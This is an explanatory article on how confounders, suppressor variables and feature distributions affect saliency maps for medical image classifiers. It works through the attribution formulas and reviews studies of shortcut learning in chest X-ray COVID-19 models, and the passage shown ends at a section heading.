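# How confounding noise and feature distributions affect attribution maps in medical imaging

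## What is an attribution map, and what can mislead it?

An attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map, is a heatmap that scores each pixel or region of an image by its contribution to a model's output. In medical imaging it usually appears beside a diagnosis. For example, a neural network might give a chest radiograph a score of 0.91 for pneumonia, and a second program then colours the image from blue to red, with red over the parts that contributed most. A radiologist who sees red over a cloudy patch in the lower lung may well conclude that the network has found the pneumonia.

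Developers add attribution maps because a network's output is the result of a very large number of multiplications and additions and comes with no explanation. *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues, 2021) counts these maps as one of nine families of interpretability methods and lists uses from grading brain tumours on MRI to detecting COVID-19 on chest films. Most of these methods work on a trained network without changing it.

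The map's colours can mislead in two ways. The network may have learned something other than the disease, or the map may poorly reflect what the network does. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know roughly how the scores are computed.

### How the methods compute a score

Write $f(x)$ for the network's output on an image $x$ whose pixels have brightness $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The simplest map is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$, where the size of the weight $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the slopes of that function are the partial derivatives of the output. The map is their size:

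$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high score in a gradient map means that a tiny change in the pixel's brightness would shift the model's output a lot. This sensitivity differs from the pixel's contribution to the output. Suppose a model's pneumonia output rises as a patch in the lung grows whiter, then levels off once the patch is white enough. A very white patch causes a high output, but the gradient there is zero because whitening the patch further changes nothing. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the rise from 0 to 1 is due entirely to $x$.

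Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$ to the film. The baseline, often an all-black image, stands for "no information".

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the computer approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps, each using a slightly brighter version of the film. The pixel scores then add up to approximately $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors, the pixel's distance from the baseline and the gradients accumulated between the baseline and the film. The distance factor is one reason the choice of baseline matters, because a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline.

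Grad-CAM gives a much coarser picture. A convolutional network passes the image through layers of small filters, and each filter $k$ produces a feature map $A^k$, a grid that records where in the image the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, usually take the last of these layers. They average the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for that feature map, add the weighted maps together, and replace negative values with zero:

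$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

In two networks that Selvaraju and colleagues discuss, the grid measures 14 by 14 cells, and a program must stretch it before laying it over the image. On a film of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16, so the smooth red area contains far less detail than it appears to. The method also removes negative values because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the features that raise the score of the class in question, so evidence against pneumonia does not appear on the map.

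Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) keeps the sign. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begin with the output and share it out backwards, layer by layer. A neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes to each neuron $i$ that fed it a share in proportion to what $i$ supplied, which is $i$'s activation $a_i$ times the weight $w_{ik}$ of the connection:

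$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Each neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives, and the relevances in every layer, down to the pixels, add up to $f(x)$. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP to tissue slides and shows pixels that support a class in red and pixels that contradict it in blue. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. The formula above, for instance, fails when the denominator is zero and has to be modified. Several variants therefore share the name LRP, and they can produce different maps.

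The other common methods alter the image and record how the output changes, without looking inside the network. For occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, move a grey square across the image and record the probability of the class at each position. The areas that matter most are those where covering them lowers the probability most. The network has to run once for every position, and the size of the square limits the resolution. Radiographs also don't normally contain grey squares, so the probability may drop simply because the network never saw anything similar in training, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues point out for altered images in general.

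LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It greys out a random subset of them, runs the network on the altered image, and repeats this many times with different subsets. It then fits a linear model to predict the network's output from which superpixels were left visible, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients become the superpixels' scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain a model that classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The radiographic counterpart would be a model that responds to the overall exposure of the film.

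SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as players and the output as the payoff. Add the features one at a time, in every possible order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

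Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. For a linear model with independent features, the sum simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, the weight times the feature's difference from its average. An image has too many subsets of features to evaluate them all, so programs sample them. They often fill in the missing features as though these were independent of the ones still present, but neighbouring pixels in an X-ray are not independent.

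Integrated Gradients and the Shapley average can disagree about the same network even when both are calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both variables and an input of $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. This could represent a score limited by the weaker of two signs. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the limiting value all along the path from baseline to input. The Shapley average credits half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

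### Three questions behind one heatmap

These formulas contain the network, the image and sometimes reference values from other images, but not the patient's actual diagnosis or the outline of a lesion. If a method works, it shows which pixels the network's output depends on. People often assume the map also shows which pixels are associated with the disease and where the lesion is.

The network determines which pixels its output depends on, and a map's faithfulness is the degree to which it marks those pixels. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020) use the word fidelity in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, and their definition requires, in part, that an explanation be truthful to the model.

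A pixel is statistically associated with a diagnosis if its brightness varies with the diagnosis across images from many patients. A network can depend on pixels that have no such association. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) takes up the statistical association property (SAP), a requirement from earlier work by Wilming and colleagues. Under SAP, a feature should receive importance only if it is statistically associated with the label.

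Localisation is the degree to which an attribution map marks the lesion, whether or not the model uses the lesion to make its prediction. Researchers measure it by comparing the map with a ground-truth mask, the set of pixels that an expert outlined or an experimenter planted. The lesion's location is a fact about the patient's anatomy and does not depend on the model.

The early papers already differ on how much these questions overlap. Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with high gradients to correspond to the object's location, and used their maps to find objects in photographs. Zeiler and Fergus treated it as an open question whether a network identifies the object or just uses the surrounding context.

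The three answers all differ for a chest film with a hospital tag. Suppose two hospitals pool their films to train a pneumonia classifier. Hospital A is a referral centre and contributes mostly films of patients with pneumonia. Its technicians put a lettered tag in the upper corner of every film. Hospital B contributes mostly films of healthy people and uses no tag. One film from hospital A shows the tag and a white patch in the lower right lung.

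The lesion is the patch. Across the pooled archive, the pixels of both the patch and the tag are associated with the diagnosis. Nobody can tell from the film which pixels the output depends on, because that depends on what the network learned. A network may respond to the patch, or it may rely on the tag alone. If it relies on the tag alone, the correct map is red in the corner and blank over both lungs. That map is faithful to the network but useless for locating the lesion. The association also changes with the archive. Every film from hospital A bears the tag, so within that hospital the tag doesn't help predict the diagnosis.

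### What can get in the way

In the example, the hospital is a confounder, a variable that influences both an image feature (the tag) and the diagnosis label. The tag therefore predicts the label in the training data despite having no medical connection to pneumonia, which makes it a spurious cue. Some researchers, including Clark and colleagues, use the term "confounder" more loosely and sometimes apply it to the visible mark itself.

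Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on other cues in place of signs of disease. Real cases are rarely as simple as a lettered tag. Clark and colleagues mention portable radiographic markers and chest tubes as features that models may rely on in this way. Staff tend to use a portable X-ray machine when a patient is too ill to travel to the radiology department, so severity of illness affects both the marker on the film and the chance of a serious diagnosis. A chest tube is connected to the disease through treatment. A doctor inserts it to treat, say, a collapsed lung, so its presence means that somebody has already made the diagnosis. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a data set in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the answer.

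A suppressor, by contrast, is a feature unrelated to the label that a model uses to subtract noise from an informative feature. Suppose exposure varies from film to film for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. The brightness of a patch in the lung then depends on both disease and exposure, while the brightness of the strip of plain air beside the patient's shoulder depends only on exposure. A good classifier can use the strip to correct the patch for exposure. Its output then depends on the strip, although the strip on its own carries no information about the disease. A faithful map would have to mark the strip, so it could not also satisfy the statistical association property.

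Exposure changes the brightness of the whole film, but much other variation has a finer pattern. Structured noise is the general term for image variation that is unrelated to the diagnosis and correlated between pixels. Examples include the texture of dense breast tissue on a mammogram and the slow drift in brightness across an MRI slice from the scanner's receiving coil. Averaging over neighbouring pixels largely removes independent speckle but not structured noise, which can look much like a small lesion.

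Salience is how strongly a structure stands out in an image by brightness or contrast. On a chest film, a pacemaker and the metal letter marking the patient's left side are among the most salient objects, while an early tumour may hardly stand out. Salience depends only on the image, not on what a model has learned, so a simple edge detector can find salient structures without any training on diagnoses.

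The feature distribution describes how the intensity, size, location and frequency of image features vary across a set of images. A screening programme finds mostly small, faint lung nodules, whereas a cancer centre sees many large masses, and their scanners may differ as well. Such differences often come from case mix, the kinds of patients, lesions and images that make up a group. They directly affect attribution maps. For example, a Grad-CAM cell of 16 by 16 pixels can fit inside a large mass, but it would cover a nodule eight pixels wide and a good deal of the healthy lung around it.

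### A misled model or a misleading map

Suppose the map for the film from hospital A shows the tag in red. If the network relies on the tag, the map is correct and exposes a flaw in the network, which may fail at any hospital without that tag. If the network ignores the tag and responds to the white patch, the map is wrong, and developers who believe it might discard or retrain a sound model.

The opposite error is harder to notice. A network may rely on the tag while the map shows red over the lung. A radiologist would expect that map from a good classifier, and so has no reason to inquire further. Markus and colleagues caution that explanations cannot guarantee that a model has properties such as robustness or fairness, and relying on the explanation in this case would do harm.

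Even a correct attribution map can lead to the wrong conclusion. Salahuddin and colleagues stress that a heatmap does not show how a region contributes to the prediction, and that the same region can be highlighted for several different classes. If a chest tube crosses the collapsed part of a lung, a highlight over that area is equally consistent with a network that has learned to detect the collapse and one that has learned to detect the tube.

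Readers cannot tell from the map alone which of these situations holds. Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to separate errors of the model from errors of the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead of from tests on images. Clark and colleagues listed several reasons why a map might mark a watermark, and these also apply to the tag. The network may have learned that the mark predicts the class, which is the only case in which the map has exposed a shortcut. The network may instead use the mark as a suppressor, or the mark may have been absent from all the training images, or it may simply be salient.

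One way to test whether the network relies on the tag is to paint it out and run the network again. If the pneumonia score hardly changes, the tag was not necessary for that film's score. If the score falls, the missing tag is probably the reason, though the painted corner could also have lowered the score if it looks unlike the training images. Either result may not hold for other films.

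## Have maps exposed the shortcuts that clinical models learn?

Maps have exposed shortcuts in several clinical models, and the best documented case concerns COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, many groups published networks that detected the infection on chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a classifier to find out what it had learned.

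Their training data was assembled the same way as in published work. The 408 positive films, from 262 patients, came from a repository of figures in scientific papers and images from websites. The 112,120 negative films, from 30,805 patients, all came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore separated the positive films from the negative ones perfectly.

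The network did well on held-out films from the same two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Training on the Spanish films and testing on the original ones also caused a large drop, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues tested explanations other than shortcuts. Simpler networks did no better at the new hospitals. Because many infected patients have clear lungs, the researchers also counted a Spanish film as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

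### What the maps added

The drop in performance showed that something had failed to transfer. To find out what, DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. They used COVID-negative training films as baselines, so each map showed which pixels made the output for a film differ from the output for a typical negative film.

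Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the patient's left or right side. The style of these markers differed between the sources. Other maps highlighted arrows and annotations that appeared only in the images taken from papers and websites. The image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart also scored highly, although radiologists do not routinely use them to assess COVID-19.

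DeGrave and colleagues then edited the films to test two of these cues. When they swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative film, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 on the positive film (about 280 times lower odds) and rose by 13.85 on the negative one (about a million times higher). For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Judging by the reported p-values, none lowered the positive film's score as much, and only four raised the negative film's score more. When they moved the shoulders of a negative film up to the top corners, where they tend to appear on the positive films, the log odds rose by 6.57.

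They also trained a pair of generative networks to redraw negative films as positive ones and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also frequently added or removed markers and altered the borders. These changes show which differences a network could use, but the edited films are better evidence of what the classifier did use, at least for the markers and the shoulders. They did not run that test on the diaphragm or the heart outline, so the evidence that the classifier used those is weaker.

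These results make a good case for using maps, partly because testing at another hospital can also miss shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original one. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can rely on it and still perform well on the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of disease.

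Text and shoulders had both come up before, with a different disease. According to DeGrave and colleagues, a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues found that networks could learn to detect pneumonia from differences in the text on radiographs. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, add that the network in that study often gave importance to the patient's shoulder.

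The team audited hundreds of COVID-19 model variants, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, so the result did not depend on a single training run. These were mostly research models, though. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that their clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*.

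### Better data, and weaker evidence

One possible remedy is to collect positive and negative films from the same hospitals. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, trained ten published designs on 20,515 examinations from British NHS hospitals. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. On films from Leeds, which supplied no training data, the ten designs scored 0.65 to 0.78. On films from Granada in Spain they scored 0.59 to 0.71, although part of that drop may come from a much narrower definition of a positive case in the Spanish data.

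For the best design, Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the margins of the heart. A finer gradient-based map also highlighted heart monitor wires, implanted ports, breathing tubes and annotations. Harkness and colleagues say only that these may be shortcuts, and they did not edit the films to test this.

Their strongest supporting evidence concerns the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff often X-ray very ill patients from front to back because these patients can't get into the standard position. Such films made up 83% of the positive training images but 65% of the negative ones, and the best design raised more false alarms on them. Beam direction is therefore a plausible shortcut, and the marks along the heart borders are consistent with it, since the heart's outline changes with beam direction.

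Harkness and colleagues also retrained the top three designs on films cropped to a box around the lungs. The best one's score at Leeds fell from 0.78 to 0.77. They suggest that cropping removed useful but non-clinical annotations, but a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence for this. Cropping also doesn't remove tubes and wires that lie over the chest.

### An attention head that points at text

More recent work looks for shortcuts inside the network. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a network that cuts an image into 196 patches and passes information between them through 144 units called attention heads. Each head gives patch $i$ a weight $a_i$, and the weights add up to 1. The head then passes on a weighted sum,

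$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a list of numbers computed from the patch.

On a film with "D CLINO" printed in the corner, one attention head stood out by putting 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch, when an even spread would give each patch about 0.5%. Muhumuza and Kalenzi flagged a film as one where the head attended to the corner text if the head's average attention in the top-left corner was more than twice that in the central region. They flagged 123 of 200 chest films. Painting over the corner with a realistic tissue texture raised attention to the lungs by a factor of 1.52 on the flagged films and made almost no difference on the others. Two other transformers had similar heads.

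So this head does respond to the text, but it is much less clear whether that response is a diagnostic shortcut. The network had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, so at that stage the head could not have learned that hospital text predicts disease. The flagged films also had higher local contrast in the corner, which suggests that the head responds to contrast of any kind. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then trained the whole network further on 200 chest films, and 121 of the 123 flagged films stayed flagged. They argue that the training put no pressure on the network to drop a useful cue, but so little training may have barely changed the head.

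The important test is whether switching the head off changes the diagnosis more often on flagged films than on others, and it did not. In a classifier fine-tuned on chest films, the predicted label changed on 4.9% of the flagged films and 5.2% of the others (p = 0.340). Switching off three suspect heads together changed 9.8% and 11.7%, respectively (p = 0.532). Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that many other heads carry the same information and compensate for the loss. That is possible, but the results are equally consistent with a classifier whose diagnoses never depended on the text. Painting out the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes would help distinguish these explanations, but the painting experiment they describe measured only attention.

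A large attention weight is weak evidence by itself that the model used a patch, because attention weights describe only one step of the calculation. If $v_i$ in the formula is small, a patch with a large weight still adds little to the sum, and later layers may not use what it adds. By the middle of the network, each patch's numbers also contain information from other patches, so the model can attend to the corner without using what is printed there.

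### Tests that need no map

Researchers can also look for shortcuts without knowing where they are. If a model can still make the diagnosis when the relevant anatomy is hidden, it must be using something else. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) applied this test to 93,203 chest films from PadChest, a Spanish archive. They trained networks on five versions of the films: whole, with the lungs blacked out, with everything outside the lungs blacked out, and two more that used a rectangular box instead of the exact lung outline.

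A network trained on whole films detected pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, with an AUC of 0.86 when the lungs were missing. When only the lungs were visible, its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Networks trained and tested on films with the entire box blacked out reached an AUC of at least 0.74 on all five conditions.

A radiology resident with five years of experience tried the same task and found two of the 35 cases of disease on films without the lungs. One of the two was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks were therefore using cues that this resident could not. Networks trained without the lungs also did poorly on whole films from an American archive, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, as one would expect if the useful cues were specific to PadChest.

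The test is imperfect because blacking out the lungs along their exact outline leaves their shape visible, which can carry information about disease. Some of the fluid may also lie just outside the outline. The AUC for effusion rose to 0.91 when the same network was given the whole box around the lungs, and Sourget and colleagues suggest that it used structures close to them. The 0.47 may partly reflect that the films were unlike any the network had trained on. The networks trained on boxed-out films avoid both the shape problem and the unfamiliarity, so they are the stronger evidence.

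Clinicians diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. On eye photographs, the networks reached an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc visible and at most 0.58 with it hidden, which at first seemed more reassuring. But when Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area for only one group, healthy or glaucoma, the AUC rose to 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. The network was evidently sensitive to the size of the visible disc area, which does not by itself indicate glaucoma. A map that marked the disc would look sensible and would not reveal the problem.

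### Does correcting the map correct the model?

If a map shows a network using the shoulder, researchers can train the network until the map highlights the right region instead. Viviano and colleagues tested whether this makes networks work better on new data, which they initially believed it would.

Two sets of chest films each had a deliberate confounder. In the first set, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in training came from one archive while 90% of the healthy ones came from another. The test films reversed this pattern. In the second set, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the direction of the X-ray beam was the confounder instead of the archive. A network that relied on the archive or the beam direction would therefore do badly on the test films.

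Their training methods used a mask of the region that ought to matter. ActDiff scrambles the pixels outside the mask and penalises any difference between the network's internal response to the scrambled film and its response to the whole one. GradMask penalises gradients that fall outside the mask. With $o$ for the internal response, $m$ for the mask and $\hat y_0, \hat y_1$ for the two class scores, the penalties are

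$$\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{scrambled}}) - o(x)\rVert_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\left\lVert \frac{\partial\,|\hat y_0-\hat y_1|}{\partial x}\,(1-m)\right\rVert_2 .$$

As a simple control, they also trained a network on scrambled films alone. They scored the maps by intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the highest-scoring pixels divided by the area that the two cover together. These are the results for input-gradient maps on the test films:

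| Training method | Archive confounder: AUC | Archive: map IoU | Beam confounder: AUC | Beam: map IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Scrambled films only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

Without a confounder, standard training gave AUCs of 0.93 and 0.76. With the beam confounder, ActDiff recovered most of the lost performance, but its maps got slightly worse. GradMask produced the best maps, but its classifier was no better than chance. With the archive confounder, ActDiff and GradMask improved both AUC and the maps. Training on scrambled films gave the highest AUC but did not improve the maps.

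Viviano and colleagues first tried a synthetic task, counting crosses in images where a small box in the corner revealed the answer. Better maps did accompany better performance on this task. The box occupied its own part of the image, whereas the direction of the X-ray beam changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso appear at once. A mask cannot separate a confounder from the disease when both lie inside the mask.

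The experiments were limited by small samples and severe confounders. In the archive experiment, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the film, so a high IoU did not mean that the map highlighted the heart. The maps were still of some use. Averaged over 500 test films, those of the confounded networks showed more reliance on the shoulders than those of networks trained without the confounder. However, a model with a better map was not necessarily a better model.

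Work on training that constrains the map has continued. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained 224 networks on seven chest conditions, using boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. They took the higher-scoring half of each Grad-CAM map and added a penalty for the share of it that fell outside the boxes:

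$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \alpha\,(1 - \text{share inside the boxes})$$

The maps became more concentrated on the marked regions, while accuracy stayed similar. In the example Faruqui and Dubey plot, peak accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, because Faruqui and Dubey tested on films from the same dataset, where any shortcut would still work. Viviano and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they removed the archive confounder. GradMask raised the map's IoU from 0.48 to 0.55 but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. Similar accuracy with better maps could mean either that the networks had switched to signs of disease or that they still used the old cues and Grad-CAM no longer showed them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test on films where the shortcut fails.

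As $\alpha$ rose from 0.25 to 1, more of the map's total score fell inside the boxes, but the share of the higher-scoring half inside them fell on average. The penalty is meant to increase that share, so even the map did not respond to training in a simple way.

### Cues that somebody could recognise

Maps helped most when the cue was a visible object in a particular place and the investigators knew what it was. DeGrave and colleagues recognised a laterality marker and knew that it had no bearing on COVID-19, so they could swap it. Sourget and colleagues likewise recognised a pacemaker marked by SHAP maps for an enlarged heart, and knew that pacemakers often accompany heart disease but do not enlarge the heart.

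On films without the lungs, the SHAP maps marked patches near the edge of the image, and Sourget and colleagues found no apparent reason for the network to use them. They also warn that SHAP explains one image at a time, so it may miss a cue, such as scanner noise, that can run through a whole set of films. Researchers have since planted such cues deliberately to test whether a map helps someone who does not know what to look for.

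## Why do maps mark background that carries no sign of disease?

The markers and shoulders in the COVID-19 films predicted the label in the training data. But even a correctly computed map of the best possible classifier can mark background that does not predict the label. This happens when the classifier uses a suppressor, such as the strip of plain air beside the shoulder whose brightness depends only on exposure. An example with two pixels shows why.

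Let $y$ be $+1$ for a patient with the disease and $-1$ for a healthy one, with equal numbers of each. Let $x_1$ be the brightness of a patch in the lung and $x_2$ the brightness of the strip, both measured from their averages:

$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = n_2$$

The noise terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, because exposure brightens or darkens both pixels together. Neither depends on $y$, so the strip has the same distribution in sick and healthy patients. A classifier given only the strip would be right half the time.

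### Subtracting the noise

The most accurate classifier that uses only the patch reports disease whenever $x_1$ is above zero. It misses a sick patient when $n_1$ falls below $-1$, which happens 16% of the time, and it gives false positives equally often for healthy patients. Its accuracy is therefore about 84%.

Now let the classifier subtract some multiple $k$ of the strip from the patch. The result is $y + (n_1 - k n_2)$. The part that depends on the disease has not changed, but the variance of the noise has:

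$$\mathrm{Var}(n_1 - k n_2) = 1 + k^2 - 1.6k$$

This variance is smallest at $k = 0.8$, where it equals 0.36. The best linear classifier is therefore $f(x) = x_1 - 0.8x_2$, with weights $(1, -0.8)$ or any positive multiple of them. The noise now has a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, so an error requires noise more than 1.67 standard deviations from its mean. Accuracy rises to about 95%.

The strip helps once the patch is known. A bright patch on a film with a dark strip is more suspicious than an equally bright patch on a film with a bright strip, where exposure probably accounts for some of the brightness.

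The example derives from work on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one channel that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the brain signal perfectly and gives both channels weights of equal size.

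A suppressor can even have the larger weight. In another of their examples, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second 0.04, yet the best classifier gives the second twice the weight of the first. The size of a weight depends partly on the scale of the measurement. If the strip's brightness varied only a quarter as much from film to film, its weight would have to be $-3.2$ to subtract the same noise.

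### The scores that common methods give

Take a film with $x = (1.5, 1.0)$. The output is $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$, so the classifier correctly or incorrectly reports disease. These are the scores for the two pixels, with a baseline of zero for Integrated Gradients and averages of zero for SHAP:

| Method | Patch | Strip |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| SHAP, treating the pixels as independent | 1.5 | −0.8 |
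| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | 0.91 | −0.21 |

The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so a map that shows only the size of the gradient would give the strip 0.8. Integrated Gradients and the ordinary form of SHAP both give 1.5 and −0.8, because the baseline and the averages are all zero, which leaves each weight times the pixel's brightness. The basic LRP formula gives the same values.

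Allowing for the correlation reduces the strip's score, but not to zero. If the program adds the strip first, the expected output stays at 0. If it adds the patch first, the expected output is 1.12, and adding the strip then lowers it by 0.42 to 0.7. SHAP averages the strip's effect over the two orders, so the strip's score is −0.21.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived such scores for the whole family of two-feature problems with Gaussian noise. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the standard deviations of the two noise terms and $c$ for their correlation. The best weights are in the ratio

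$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},$$

so the classifier uses the second feature whenever $c$ is not zero. In that case the gradient, LIME, Integrated Gradients and both forms of SHAP all give it importance. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print for Integrated Gradients contains squared feature values, which does not follow from the definition for a linear model. With the correct formula the score is still non-zero unless the feature happens to equal its baseline.)

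Their result also covers counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an image that would alter the diagnosis. For the film above, the smallest change that brings the output to zero darkens the patch by 0.43 and brightens the strip by 0.34. The strip shows air, so brightening it doesn't correspond to any change in the patient's disease.

A few methods assigned the suppressor an attribution of exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues say this is because these methods use the statistics of the training data, including the correlations between features. The best known is the one that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed for brain recordings.

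### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish backward models from forward models. A classifier is a backward model because it works back from the measurements to the condition that produced them. Its weights describe how to extract a signal. A forward model, $x = a\,y + \text{noise}$, describes how the signal $y$ appears in each measurement, and the entries of $a$ form an activation pattern. In the two-pixel example, the true pattern is $(1, 0)$ because the disease changes the patch but not the strip.

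The right direction depends on the purpose. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs weights that extract the signal well, and it matters little which channels they use. A surgeon deciding which brain tissue to remove needs to know where the signal comes from. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on classifier weights could cut the wrong areas and miss the tissue that should be removed.

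For a linear classifier, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, $\Sigma_x$, turns them into a pattern:

$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The variance of the patch is 2 in this matrix, 1 from the disease and 1 from the noise. The multiplication gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

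The output also has a variance of 1.36, so dividing $\Sigma_x w$ by it gives exactly $(1, 0)$. The division only rescales the pattern, and some researchers skip it. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* includes it, while *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* uses $\Sigma_x w$ alone.

Each entry of $\Sigma_x w$ is the covariance between one pixel and the classifier's output. The strip's entry is zero because the classifier subtracts just enough of the strip to cancel the exposure noise in the patch, so over many films the output does not vary with the strip.

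That zero depends on the classifier subtracting the right amount. A classifier that ignored the strip would have weights $(1, 0)$, and the same formula would give the pattern $(1, 0.4)$. The map would then assign importance to the strip even though the classifier does not use it and it has no association with the disease. Using each pixel's covariance with the diagnosis $y$ instead of with the output avoids this, but it gives $(1, 0)$ for any classifier, so the map contains no information about the classifier.

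The formula also gives one pattern for the whole classifier instead of a map for each patient, and it applies only to linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal.

### How much importance goes astray

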